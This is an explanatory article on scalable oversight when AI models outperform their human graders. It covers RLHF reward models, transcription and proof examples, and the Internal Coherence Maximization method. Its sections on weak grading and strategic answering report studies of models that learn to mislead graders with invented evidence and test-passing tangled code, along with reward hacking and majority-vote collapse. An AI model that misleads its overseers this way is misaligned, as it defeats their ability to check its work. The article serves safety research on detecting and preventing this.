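# Scalable oversight of AI models that exceed human experts in narrow domains: what it assumes and where it may fail

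## What changes when a model knows more than the people who grade it?

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems doing work that people cannot reliably check. Developers of language models rely on people to write example answers, compare pairs of replies, and supply the correct answers that a model's attempts must match. This assumes that somebody can tell a right answer from a wrong one. In some narrow fields, including speech transcription and parts of mathematics, models are now good enough that the available graders often cannot do this, or can do so only with great effort. The model may then learn the graders' mistakes.

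### Where people enter the training

Training starts with pretraining. A neural network receives an enormous amount of text and, at every position, assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that actually followed, which amounts to minimising

$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

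Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Nobody grades its answers at this stage. Human judgement enters through the training text, which people mostly wrote and developers selected, and which contains both expert knowledge and popular errors. A base model predicts what a document is likely to contain, so it may have absorbed a fact and still not give it when asked. Elicitation means getting a model to use or report knowledge it already has, rather than teaching it something new.

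Developers then usually train the model to imitate example answers, and after that they use reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, each receives a score (the reward), and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the score comes from people at one remove. Graders look at two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to produce scores $r$ that fit those choices, commonly through the Bradley–Terry formula:

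$$P(\text{grader prefers } a \text{ to } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}.$$

The language model then trains against $r$ on far more answers than the graders read. The reward model copies the graders' habits, good and bad. According to *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, reward models often give more weight to an answer's length, or its agreement with the user, than to its factual correctness, and a major reason is that graders lack knowledge or time or have ordinary human biases. The paper proposes adjusting the formula to account for how well a grader's verdict is likely to match their real preferences, which helps only if somebody can estimate where the graders are weak.

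Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with an automatic check. A program compares the model's final answer with a gold label (the correct answer, from a trusted source), runs the model's code against a test suite, or passes its proof to a proof checker. Nobody reads the individual answers, but people still have to supply the gold labels, write the tests or state the theorems, and any mistakes they make there carry over into the reward.

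### Scalable oversight and its two strategies

The meaning of "scalable oversight" has shifted. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues used the term in 2016 for the problem of making limited human oversight go far enough. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), by Bowman and colleagues, defined it as the problem of overseeing AI systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. Money can relieve the first problem, a shortage of grading time, but it helps much less when graders lack competence.

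One strategy is to help the human judge by having other models point out flaws or argue opposite sides, so that a person can assess answers they could not assess alone. The alternative is to do without that judge and take the training signal from the model's agreement with itself, easier questions that people can still grade, or checks outside the model. Usage of the term "scalable oversight" varies. Leike (2024), in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reserves it for helping the judge and treats generalisation from tasks people can supervise as a separate direction.

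It is uncertain how much of this is used outside the laboratory. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented case of a frontier AI company using such protocols in production. That may well be right for debate between models, but it is harder to reconcile with the use of simpler forms of AI assistance. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) includes AI-generated feedback guided by written principles in the same field, and Leike listed that technique among the ways "we train our models".

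Leike's talk also describes the underlying problem. The model has to answer a yes-or-no question about an AI system's output, such as whether a statement is true or whether a person came to harm during a long run of an agent's actions. A correct label exists, but the people training the model have only proxies for it. They want the model to classify as accurately as its knowledge allows.

Leike suggests testing oversight methods on tasks that have labels, since without them it seems nobody could tell whether a method had worked. Researchers can get labels by running a program or by paying a better expert than the graders in their experiment. Neither approach works for the hardest cases, where no better expert is available. As a partial substitute, he suggests inserting a flaw into an answer of unknown quality, which very probably makes it worse than the original. It is difficult to make these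 flaws look like natural mistakes. Leike also concedes that many of these tasks are fuzzy and may not have a single answer, so the idea of a hidden truth is partly an idealisation.

A model exceeds human expertise in a narrow domain if, on a particular kind of question, it is right more often than the best judges its developers can employ, given the time those judges have. This definition doesn't cover the model's ability on other kinds of questions. Suppose that on 100 yes-or-no questions the model gets 95 right and the grader 90, and that they disagree on nine. Then the model is right on seven of the nine and the grader on two. Training the model to match the grader would correct two of its answers but make seven others wrong.

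Even when a model produces better answers than any person could, people may still be able to check them.

### Speech recognition

Transcription reached this point early. Researchers score a system by its word error rate, the number of words it inserts, omits or gets wrong divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. When people read aloud from a script, the script can serve as the reference. But conversation has no objective standard outside human transcription, as *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out. When researchers first announced in 2017 that a machine had matched professional transcribers on telephone calls, they had scored both against transcripts made by other people.

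In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) commissioned a linguist to audit the reference transcripts for the best-known set of recorded telephone calls, with access to the output of four human transcription services. Correcting the reference transcripts cut the measured error rate of an IBM research system from 4.39% to 2.72%, and further changes to the scoring brought it to 2.30%. Under the new scoring, the two best human services had error rates of 4.33% and 4.84%. People tend to skip words that carry little meaning, which inflates their error rate, but the machine also had slightly higher precision, the share of transcribed words that are correct (98.1% against 97.5% for the better service).

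Most of the corrections, though, reversed the work of a formatting script that had expanded every contraction, turning "I'm" into "I am", rather than fixing words that transcribers had misheard. The IBM system also received the recordings already cut into utterances, which the human transcription services did not. And a human specialist corrected the references, with more material to consult than an ordinary transcriber has.

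Faulty references are still in use. Artificial Analysis staff reviewed two public datasets by hand for their transcription benchmark, *AA-WER v2.0* (2026), and found that models had been losing marks for correct transcriptions. One reference for a parliamentary speech had "third counties" where the speaker said "third countries". The corrections lowered measured error by an average of 3.5 percentage points on parliamentary speech and 5.6 on company earnings calls. After the corrections, the best system's error on the parliamentary set was 1.7%, about half the average error that the bad references had added. The staff dropped another dataset because repairing it would have taken too many judgement calls.

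Some transcription judgments have no single right answer. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) scored 11 systems on stuttered speech against two valid references, one that keeps every repetition and one that gives only the intended sentence. The systems' ranking depended on which reference was used. At low error rates, a mismatch between model and transcript may be the transcriber's mistake or a difference of convention, and the score does not distinguish the two.

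### Mathematics

In July 2026, an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomial maps that had been open since 1939. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that the result, which came on a Sunday afternoon, was verified by the next morning. Checking the answer took less than a day, although mathematicians had failed to find one for 87 years. Also that year, Anthropic's language model, Claude, produced a new result in number theory as a by-product of a failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, the 150-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic reported that two of its mathematicians went through the work to understand it and relate it to earlier results.

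That kind of reading was no longer possible in November. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, one of those mathematicians, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, which he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Landymore (2026) put the length of the unpublished prose version at 60,000 pages in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody could reasonably claim to understand such a document, take responsibility for it, or confirm it with full certainty.

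About three hours after that statement appeared, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted the result. Two tools had confirmed that the theorem is exactly the one in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, where experts had already vetted its wording.

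The association was wrong about correctness but right, for now, about understanding. Mathematicians know that the proof holds, although they can't judge its content. They only had to judge whether a short formal statement means what they mean by the Riemann hypothesis. A proof checker verified the proof itself, and few fields have anything like one.

### What weak grading does to a model

Elsewhere developers rely on people, or on reward models that imitate people, and risk reward hacking, in which the model raises its reward in a way that does not serve the reward's purpose. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human graders in a much-cited paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguished the correctness of an answer, a human grader's approval of it, and the training reward, which is an inexpensive imitation of that approval. They hypothesized that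 training hard on the imitation would raise approval but leave correctness roughly unchanged.

The researchers used small models, of about 7 billion parameters, and two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens, the model picks one of two answers to a question and argues for its choice. In APPS, a set of programming problems, it writes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes every test for that problem, 34 on average. For QuALITY, the researchers tried a task-specific reward model, fitted to human verdicts on this kind of argument, and a general one, fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, graders in a pilot study mostly wrote two or three simple tests, so during training the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests.

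The graders were 35 native English speakers experienced in reading tasks and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. They had three minutes for each QuALITY answer and ten for each program. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

| Setup | Graders' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs that graders accepted, before → after RLHF | Change in approval (points) |
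|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +6.0 |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +9.4 |
| APPS programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14.3 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups. In the first, graders had two answers to choose from and ended up doing worse than chance. Lack of effort does not explain this, because on programs they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained models invented authoritative-sounding evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the graders' own tests. A detector that reads a model's internal activations did little better than guessing, though it had been nearly perfect on a model with a deliberately planted flaw. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models got better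 at the tasks and misled graders far less often.

These figures need a large qualification because Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious problems in the code. They describe these in a longer post, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* During QuALITY training, the software cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, so the model usually could not know the answer. The reward models never received the passage. When the critics ran the original code, the model came to give the same letter about 98% of the time.

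Chandna and colleagues then reran the general-reward version, this time giving both models the full passages, using a newer language model and adding step-by-step reasoning. Reward and accuracy now rose together. When they truncated the passages again, accuracy was much lower, but it no longer fell during training as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two setups. Truncation affected about 30% of the problem descriptions in the programming task, and they would be "somewhat surprised" if flaws of this sort explained most of the effect there. Wen's group replied that truncation is common in practice, and that withholding the passage imitates human graders who have no time to read it.

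That reply works for the reward model, which is a fair stand-in for an overstretched person, but not for the language model. A model that cannot see the passage is guessing, which is close to the opposite of knowing more than its graders. The case that matters here is a model that can see the passage and a grader that cannot, and neither group reports running it on QuALITY. Wen and colleagues withheld the passage from both model and grader, and the repaired version showed it to both. The programming result comes closer to this case because its main weakness was a lax test of the kind people really use, but nobody has repeated it with human graders.

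The general worry is better supported than the numbers. *When Your AIs Deceive You* explains that graders who see only part of a situation can overestimate how good it is and reward it accordingly. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. They disagree with Wen's group about how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

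When a model knows more than its graders, the obvious solution is to hire better graders, and for much work developers still can. Where they cannot, they have to use other models to help the graders or find a training signal that does not depend on graders. Both approaches assume that developers can supervise a model, or even improve it, without reliable human judgement in its domain. If they can, something other than a competent grader must be separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

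## What must be true for a model to improve without expert judgement?

Without a competent grader, training usually relies on an assumption about the model or the questions to keep its signal accurate, and testing that assumption directly would often require the missing grader. Most of the methods researchers have tried rely on at least one of seven such assumptions. Some of these fail harmlessly and leave the model no better than before, but others fail while every metric visible during training improves, so the metrics don't reveal the failure.

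### The model already holds the knowledge

Training a model on its own answers brings in no new facts. If the model never learned the melting point of an obscure compound, agreement among its guesses won't supply it. But the training can elicit knowledge the model already has, which researchers call unsupervised elicitation when it uses no correct answers from outside the model. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) offers some support for this approach, concluding from a review of earlier work that models often hold relevant knowledge before they reliably express it.

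Knowledge is a matter of degree, though. A model might give the right answer on one attempt in three, one in a thousand, or never. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that rewarding a model for confidence helps only if it already gives good solutions a useful share of its probability. Training with a proof checker needs much less. One success in a thousand attempts may be enough, because the checker will find it and training can make similar attempts more common. After many rounds, the model may prove things it had almost no chance of proving at the start.

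The model also has to know what people are asking for. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of someone who privately prefers poems that mention the sun, a preference no model could guess from an instruction to pick the better poem.

When a model lacks the relevant knowledge, unsupervised elicitation still returns an answer. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) points out that this answer should come with low confidence. But training for agreement pushes confidence up, and can make the model confident in a guess.

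### Truth is the concept that training picks out

A model that represents which medical claims are true probably also represents which ones most doctors believe, which ones an old textbook stated, and which ones a hurried grader would accept. Each of these divides the claims in two in a fairly self-consistent way, so a procedure that looks for consistent labels could settle on any of them. Which one it settles on depends largely on salience, meaning how readily a model picks out a concept in a set of examples without being told which one is meant. Canavan and colleagues warn that the usual test datasets often contain no concept more salient than truth, so results on them may be too optimistic.

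Human labels do not remove the ambiguity. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites an older distinction between a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. Both give the same answer when the judge is right. In the earlier example, where a model and its judge disagree on nine questions, the judge's labels match the human simulator's answers on all nine, even though the model is right on seven.

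If training teaches a model to report what the judge would believe instead of what is true, more data will only make it better at doing that, and its answers may look cleaner and more consistent.

### The answer the model favours is usually right

The simplest way to get a training signal from a model alone is to sample several answers to a question and use the most common one as a pseudo-label, a model's answer that is treated in training as if it were correct. A majority-vote reward then goes to every sampled answer that matches the pseudo-label.

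The case for voting goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about group decisions. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its conditions. There are two options, everyone picks one, and the majority wins. The voters are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, and they vote independently. If each of five voters is right with probability $p$, the chance that at least three are right is

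$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}.$$

If five independent voters are each right with probability $p=0.6$, the majority is right with probability $0.346+0.259+0.078$, or 68%. At $p=0.4$ this falls to 32%, so the majority is less accurate than a single voter. With 101 voters, the figures are about 98% and 2%, so larger groups widen the difference.

How much majority voting improves a model's score depends on how its accuracy varies across questions. If a model had a 60% chance of answering each yes-or-no question correctly, taking the majority answer from five independent samples would raise its score from 60% to 68%. But suppose that, out of 100 questions, the model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on 60 of them and a 15% chance on the other 40. A single sample still scores 60% on average, but five votes raise this only to 60.6%. With a very large number of votes, the score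 returns to 60%, because the majority answer is right on all of the first 60 questions and wrong on all of the other 40.

Repeated sampling only identifies the model's most frequent answer with more certainty. Bay and Yearick (2026) state in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of questions on which the most frequent answer is correct, and more samples cannot raise it further. When the most frequent answer to a question is wrong but the model sometimes gives the right one, the chance that the right answer appears among the samples approaches 1, while the chance that the vote returns it approaches 0.

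The problem is that all the samples come from the same distribution, even though they can be independent once the question is fixed. If that distribution favours a wrong answer, drawing more independent samples will only make that bias clearer. The samples become dependent when pooled across questions, because two attempts at a hard question tend to fail together. Five different experts are likely to do better than five samples from one model only to the extent that the experts make different mistakes.

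Questions with many possible answers are kinder to voting. A right answer that turns up 30% of the time will win if seven wrong answers get 10% each. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound on how quickly this happens. If there are $m$ possible answers and the most frequent one leads the next by a margin $\gamma$, then $K$ votes return it with probability at least

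$$1-(m-1)e^{-K\gamma^2/2}.$$

If a model gives one of eight answers a 30% probability and the other seven 10% each, a vote over 400 samples will select the 30% answer with more than 99.7% probability. This doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so if the model gave the 30% to a popular misconception, the vote would select it just as reliably.

When most of a model's answers to a question share the same mistake, a majority-vote reward reinforces it. Researchers use the term "sharpening" for training that makes a model more certain of answers it already favoured, whether they are right or wrong. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that the reward encourages consistency regardless of correctness, so a model could earn the maximum reward by giving every question the same answer. Training has collapsed in this way, with real accuracy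 falling while the reward stayed high. Rewarding confidence carries a similar risk, because it helps only while the answers a model is more confident in are also more likely to be correct.

### Checking is easier than producing

A model that often answers wrongly might still recognise a right answer. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave this idea a formal definition, the generation-verification gap. One model, $f$, generates answers. A verifier, $g$, scores them, and a filter keeps or favours the answers with high scores. If $J$ is average quality, then

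$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J(f\text{ after filtering by }g)-J(f).$$

In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. Suppose the model answers correctly 40% of the time and, as a judge, accepts 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the kept answers are right and the gap is 24 points. If it accepted 80% of both kinds, the gap would be zero. If its mistakes were especially convincing, so that it accepted 80% of its wrong answers but only 50% of its right ones, the gap would be about −11 points and training on the kept answers would do harm.

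Besides a positive gap, Song and colleagues say that improvement requires the model's answers to vary in quality, since otherwise the filter has nothing to choose between, and training to bring the model up to the quality of the filtered answers.

Sudoku is the standard example of a task where solutions are easy to check. Finding a solution takes search, while checking one means looking along rows, columns and boxes. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, contrasts sudoku with two other tasks. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and proposing a new diet takes a moment, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. The gap is defined for a particular model, however, so a model that reasons badly about rows and columns has no gap even on sudoku.

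Song and colleagues used trivia as a counterexample. A model needs the same fact to check who won an obscure election as it needs to answer the question, and they found almost no gap between checking and answering. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) partly revises this. Models can recognise a half-learned fact before they can state it, and this gap usually closes once they have seen the fact often enough. Recognition helps a user who wants a candidate answer checked. It helps less with self-improvement, because while the model cannot yet produce the fact, its samples contain no right answer for the filter to keep. Models may also accept both the old answer and the new one after training on an updated fact.

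Shafayat and colleagues use a simpler definition, in which the gap is positive whenever picking one of several answers beats producing a single answer, and they count majority voting as a way of picking. Under that definition, a model can have a positive gap without checking anything, and the assumption reduces to the previous one, that the model's most common answer is usually right.

Human judges also need work that is easy to check. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gives the example of a large program full of subtle bugs. A person will miss many of them, but can much more easily judge whether a possible bug is real if a second model points it out. Confirming that a program has no flaws is harder than checking a reported flaw, particularly if the program's author wanted to hide one.

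### Learning on checkable questions carries over

Another approach is to train on questions people can check and hope that the model also improves on questions they cannot, which researchers call easy-to-hard generalisation. Hard questions may require steps that never come up in easy ones, in which case the training does little to help with them. A worse failure is that the model learns a rule that holds only on the easy questions. For example, the first plausible answer to a simple problem is usually correct, so training could reward the model for stopping there.

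Canavan and colleagues suggest that each approach might make up for the other's weakness. Unsupervised training might find the concepts that are salient in the hard questions, and labels on easy questions might then rule out the wrong ones. This would still work only if the easy labels point to the right concept.

Training with outside checks relies on the same assumption whenever developers use the model for tasks the checks don't cover. For example, a developer might train a model against test suites and then ask it for advice on software design, which the test suites don't check.

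### The model does not answer strategically

A model answers strategically if it picks answers for their effect on its training or on the people watching, rather than because it believes they are right. Such a model could give consistent answers, do well on every checkable question and still mislead people on other questions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related limit. A training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents cannot guarantee an honest one, even if every evaluation during training is correct. The theorem does not establish how likely a dishonest model is, and it does not rule out methods that favour honest agents for some other reason.

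### Someone can tell whether the result is good

A model could improve without anyone knowing, but developers need to know whether it has, because they must choose between methods and decide when to stop training, and those decisions affect the model. Shafayat and colleagues, for instance, use a reward that requires no gold labels, but they suggest using a small set of questions with gold labels to decide when to stop, before accuracy falls.

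Canavan and colleagues acknowledge a similar dependence. They score their methods on a test set with true labels, which they note would not exist for tasks beyond human ability. Some of those methods use a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. An unsupervised probe can separate statements into two groups without showing which group is true, so the researchers chose the labelling that scored better. This takes only a single yes-or-no judgement, but getting it wrong would reverse every answer.

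Developers who can pay for a few hundred careful judgements, like those of the linguist who audited the telephone transcripts, may have enough to test a method even when they have far too few to train a model.

### Which methods need which assumptions

| Method | Source of the training signal | Assumptions that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent labels made by the model | How well the labels fit together | The model holds the knowledge; truth is the concept picked out |
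| Majority-vote reward | The model's most frequent answer | The model holds the knowledge; its favoured answer is usually right |
| Training on easier questions | Gold labels that people can supply | The model holds the knowledge; truth is the concept picked out; learning carries over |
| Checks outside the model | Test suites, proof checkers and similar | Checking is easier than producing; right answers turn up at least occasionally |
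| Non-experts helped by models | Human verdicts on answers and criticisms | Checking is easier than producing, given the help; the helpers do not mislead strategically |

The assumptions about strategic answers and about knowing whether the result is good apply in nearly every case. They matter least for answers that an outside check covers, because a correct proof, for example, is correct whatever led the model to write it.

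### What people still supply

Training a model without expert judgement usually still involves people. Yang and colleagues sort training methods into five levels, according to which parts of the process need continued human input.

- L0, per-instance human supervision: people provide an answer, preference or judgement for each training example.
- L1, human-grounded evaluation: people's criteria go into a reusable judge, such as a reward model, which then scores many answers.
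- L2, reward beyond human evaluation: the reward comes from the model's confidence, agreement among its samples, an available reference text, or the outcome of running something. The tasks still mostly come from outside.
- L3, experience beyond human design: the training process also generates or selects its own tasks and environments, within goals and limits that people set.
- L4, autonomous co-evolution: the model, its rewards and its tasks all develop together, and people concentrate on intent, safety constraints and independent oversight. This level is an ideal, not a description of existing systems.

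One method can span several levels. Ordinary RLHF starts at L0, when people compare answers, and moves to L1 once the reward model takes over. Comparing a model's answer with a gold label is automatic, but it belongs at L0 because somebody has to provide a new label for each new question. A non-expert who judges every answer with a model's help is also at L0, even if the model does most of the evaluation.

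Yang and colleagues state that the ladder does not measure capability or reliability. L2 includes both majority voting, which uses the model's own answers as evidence, and proof checking, which provides evidence from outside the model that is among the strongest kinds available. Knowing that a method is at L2 therefore doesn't help much in deciding whether to trust it.

Even high on the ladder, people supply objectives, initial data, tools, environments, safety constraints and audits. Much of this is expert judgement that they exercise before the model produces anything. Wei similarly notes that answer keys and test suites take work to prepare, but checking each attempt afterwards takes little effort. Experts also vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before the proof existed.

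## How can a model be trained on labels it makes itself?

A model can label a set of questions itself and then train on those labels, given a way to choose which labels to keep. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) keeps a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a 2025 paper from researchers at Anthropic and several other institutions, introduced the method, and a later version of the paper uses it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet.

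ICM applies to classification tasks. An item might be a maths problem with a proposed solution, followed by the words "I think this Claim is", which the base model completes with True or False. ICM can also help train models that write, because a model that can pick the better of two replies can serve as their reward model.

### The score

ICM gives every labelled set $D$ a score:

$$U(D)=\alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D)-\mathcal{I}(D).$$

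$\mathcal{P}(D)$ is mutual predictability. To compute it, the algorithm hides the label of one item, puts all the other items and their labels into the base model's prompt, and reads off the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for every item and adds up the logarithms:

$$\mathcal{P}(D)=\sum_i \log p\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D\setminus\{(x_i,y_i)\}\big).$$

The sum is never above zero, and it comes close when the labels follow a pattern the model recognises. Labelling everything True also creates a pattern, so the other term, $\mathcal{I}(D)$, counts contradictions, using a simple rule that people write for each task. For instance, two different answers to the same maths problem cannot both be right, and two replies cannot each be better than the other. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 50. The researchers sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30, without checking against any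 gold labels, when the search was rejecting too many labels.

The paper illustrates the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are small automatic checks on a program, and hacking them means passing them without solving the problem. There are 16 ways to label the four statements, but statements 1 and 2 need opposite labels, and so do 3 and 4, which leaves four ways. Two of these mix the concepts, for example by treating both honesty and test-hacking as harmless. Of the other two, one treats honesty and correct code as harmless, and the other treats lying and hacking as harmless. According to the paper, the model's understanding of harmlessness makes the honest labelling more likely.

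The paper gives no numbers for this example, so the probabilities in the table below are invented. Within each row, every hidden label has the same probability, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Labels for statements 1–4 | Probability of each label given the other three | $50\,\mathcal{P}$ | $\mathcal{I}$ | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −21 | 0 | −21 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −102 | 0 | −102 |
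| False, True, True, False | 0.20 | −322 | 0 | −322 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10 | 4 | −14 |

The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order, so two contradictions give a penalty of 4. With these numbers, labelling everything True still scores highest, because a penalty of 4 is small next to a term multiplied by 50. The researchers also found that maximising the score left many contradictions in the labels, so ICM repairs them directly as well.

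### The search

With 2,560 items there are $2^{2560}$ possible labellings, far too many to try. ICM uses a search method modelled on simulated annealing, which often accepts changes that make the result worse early on but rarely does so later. This helps it avoid getting stuck.

1. Label eight items at random and repair any contradictions among them.
2. Pick an item, which may or may not have a label already. Unlabelled items with a logical link to a labelled one are about 100 times as likely to come up.
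3. Give the item whichever label the base model finds more probable, given all the other labels.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent pair of labels for the two items and choose the pair with the highest score.
5. Compare the new score with the old one. If it rose, keep the change. If it fell, keep the change with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where $\Delta$ is the (negative) change in score and $T$ is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on. Then return to step 2.

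The temperature at step $n$ is $10/(1+0.99\log n)$, with a floor of 0.01. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step, 6% at the hundredth and 2% at the thousandth.

ICM repairs inconsistencies before scoring because some of the early labels are wrong. A correct new label may clash with an old mistake, and ICM might reject the new label if it scored it straight away. The number of starting labels is a compromise. With none, the model has no examples of the task, and its accuracy is close to chance. When the researchers gave every item a starting label, either at random or from the model's unaided predictions, the search often got stuck. In a trial on 128 items, ICM needed between 2.0 and 3.9 steps per item, depending on the task.

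### How well the labels worked

The main tests used Llama 3.1 base models, with 8 billion parameters for the maths task and 70 billion for the others. For GSM8K, the model judges whether a proposed solution to a grade-school maths problem is right, including its intermediate steps. For TruthfulQA, it judges proposed answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. For Alpaca, it judges which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless. The researchers ran ICM on between 2,048 and 2,560 items per task, fine-tuned (further trained) the base model on the labels, and measured its accuracy on separate items. They ran each test three times.

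| Task | Trained on gold labels | Trained on one person's label per item | Trained on labels from GPT-4o | Trained on ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |

ICM's lead over GPT-4o is impressive because GPT-4o was a commercial chat model already trained extensively on human feedback. Contrast-Consistent Search, an older unsupervised method that trains a probe on the model's activations, reached 67%, 63% and 53%. On TruthfulQA, the 8-billion-parameter model did moderately worse with ICM labels than with gold ones, while the larger model came within about a point of its gold-label score.

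The base models had scored 48% on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca without any examples in the prompt. The researchers write that they were very sceptical of such large gains. They copied the data into a new file without the labels and reran everything, and one of them reproduced the findings on a different base model with separate code.

The gold labels in the Alpaca test set are the majority verdicts of four people, whereas each training label came from one person. ICM therefore predicted the majority opinion of a small group better than one annotator's labels did. That is useful, since collecting preferences from one annotator per item is common, but it doesn't show that the model judged replies better than people can.

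### Guessing an author's gender

The researchers also wanted a task on which base models are much better than people. They took pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be the man's. The gold labels came from the bloggers' own reports of their gender. Five annotators, all native speakers with extensive experience of reading and writing, were right on 60% of 100 test pairs and 53.8% of 48 training pairs. ICM reached 79.7% accuracy, compared with 80.5% with gold labels, while labels from the human annotators did little to bring out the model's ability.

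With a sample of 100 pairs, the human score is uncertain by about ten points either way, which is not enough to close the gap. But the annotators were not specialists in analyzing writing style and had not been told which of their earlier guesses were right. The experiment shows a model outperforming the people who were available to label the data, which is the situation this research is about, but not the best people.

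### An assistant trained without human preference labels

ICM needed changes to work on production data, because one conversation can run to thousands of tokens and a prompt cannot hold all the other labelled examples. In the larger-scale version, the base model first labels everything unaided. The algorithm then splits the items into groups, fine-tunes a copy of the model on all the groups but one, and uses that copy to relabel the group left out. Where labels contradict each other, the algorithm keeps the one the model is most confident in and changes the others to be consistent with it.

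The researchers used the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of replies this way, under the description "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". They trained a reward model on the labels and used it to train an assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning on maths, coding and instruction-following. They trained a second assistant the same way, except that its reward model was trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. On prompts from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. It also learned faster, 2.5 times as fast on chat.

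The scores in this comparison came from another reward model, the one Anthropic had built for Claude 4 Opus, so they measure how well each assistant met that model's standard. In the first version of the work, which used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues) reported that the assistant trained without human labels beat its counterpart, again with a model as the judge.

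The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench, which has known answers, explains some of the difference. With 5,000 pairs, the ICM reward model's accuracy rose from 0.69 on Haiku to 0.79 on Sonnet. The human-supervised reward model must have gained more, because it was slightly behind ICM on Haiku and ahead on Sonnet. Most of the reward models were close to chance on two hard parts of the test, difficult chat and a version of the maths questions. The exception was the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels, which scored 0.66.

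The researchers suspect that the human labels are better on maths and code. They still expect unsupervised training to work better once models far exceed people at the tasks. That may happen, but unsupervised training did less well relative to human labels on Sonnet, the stronger model, than on Haiku, and careful human labels helped most on hard questions. ICM's clearest advantage was saving the cost of human labels. With 5,000 unlabelled pairs, it beat training on 512 human labels by 6% on Sonnet and 15.2% on Haiku, so it looks attractive where expert labels are scarce.

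### What happened when the researchers removed parts of the method

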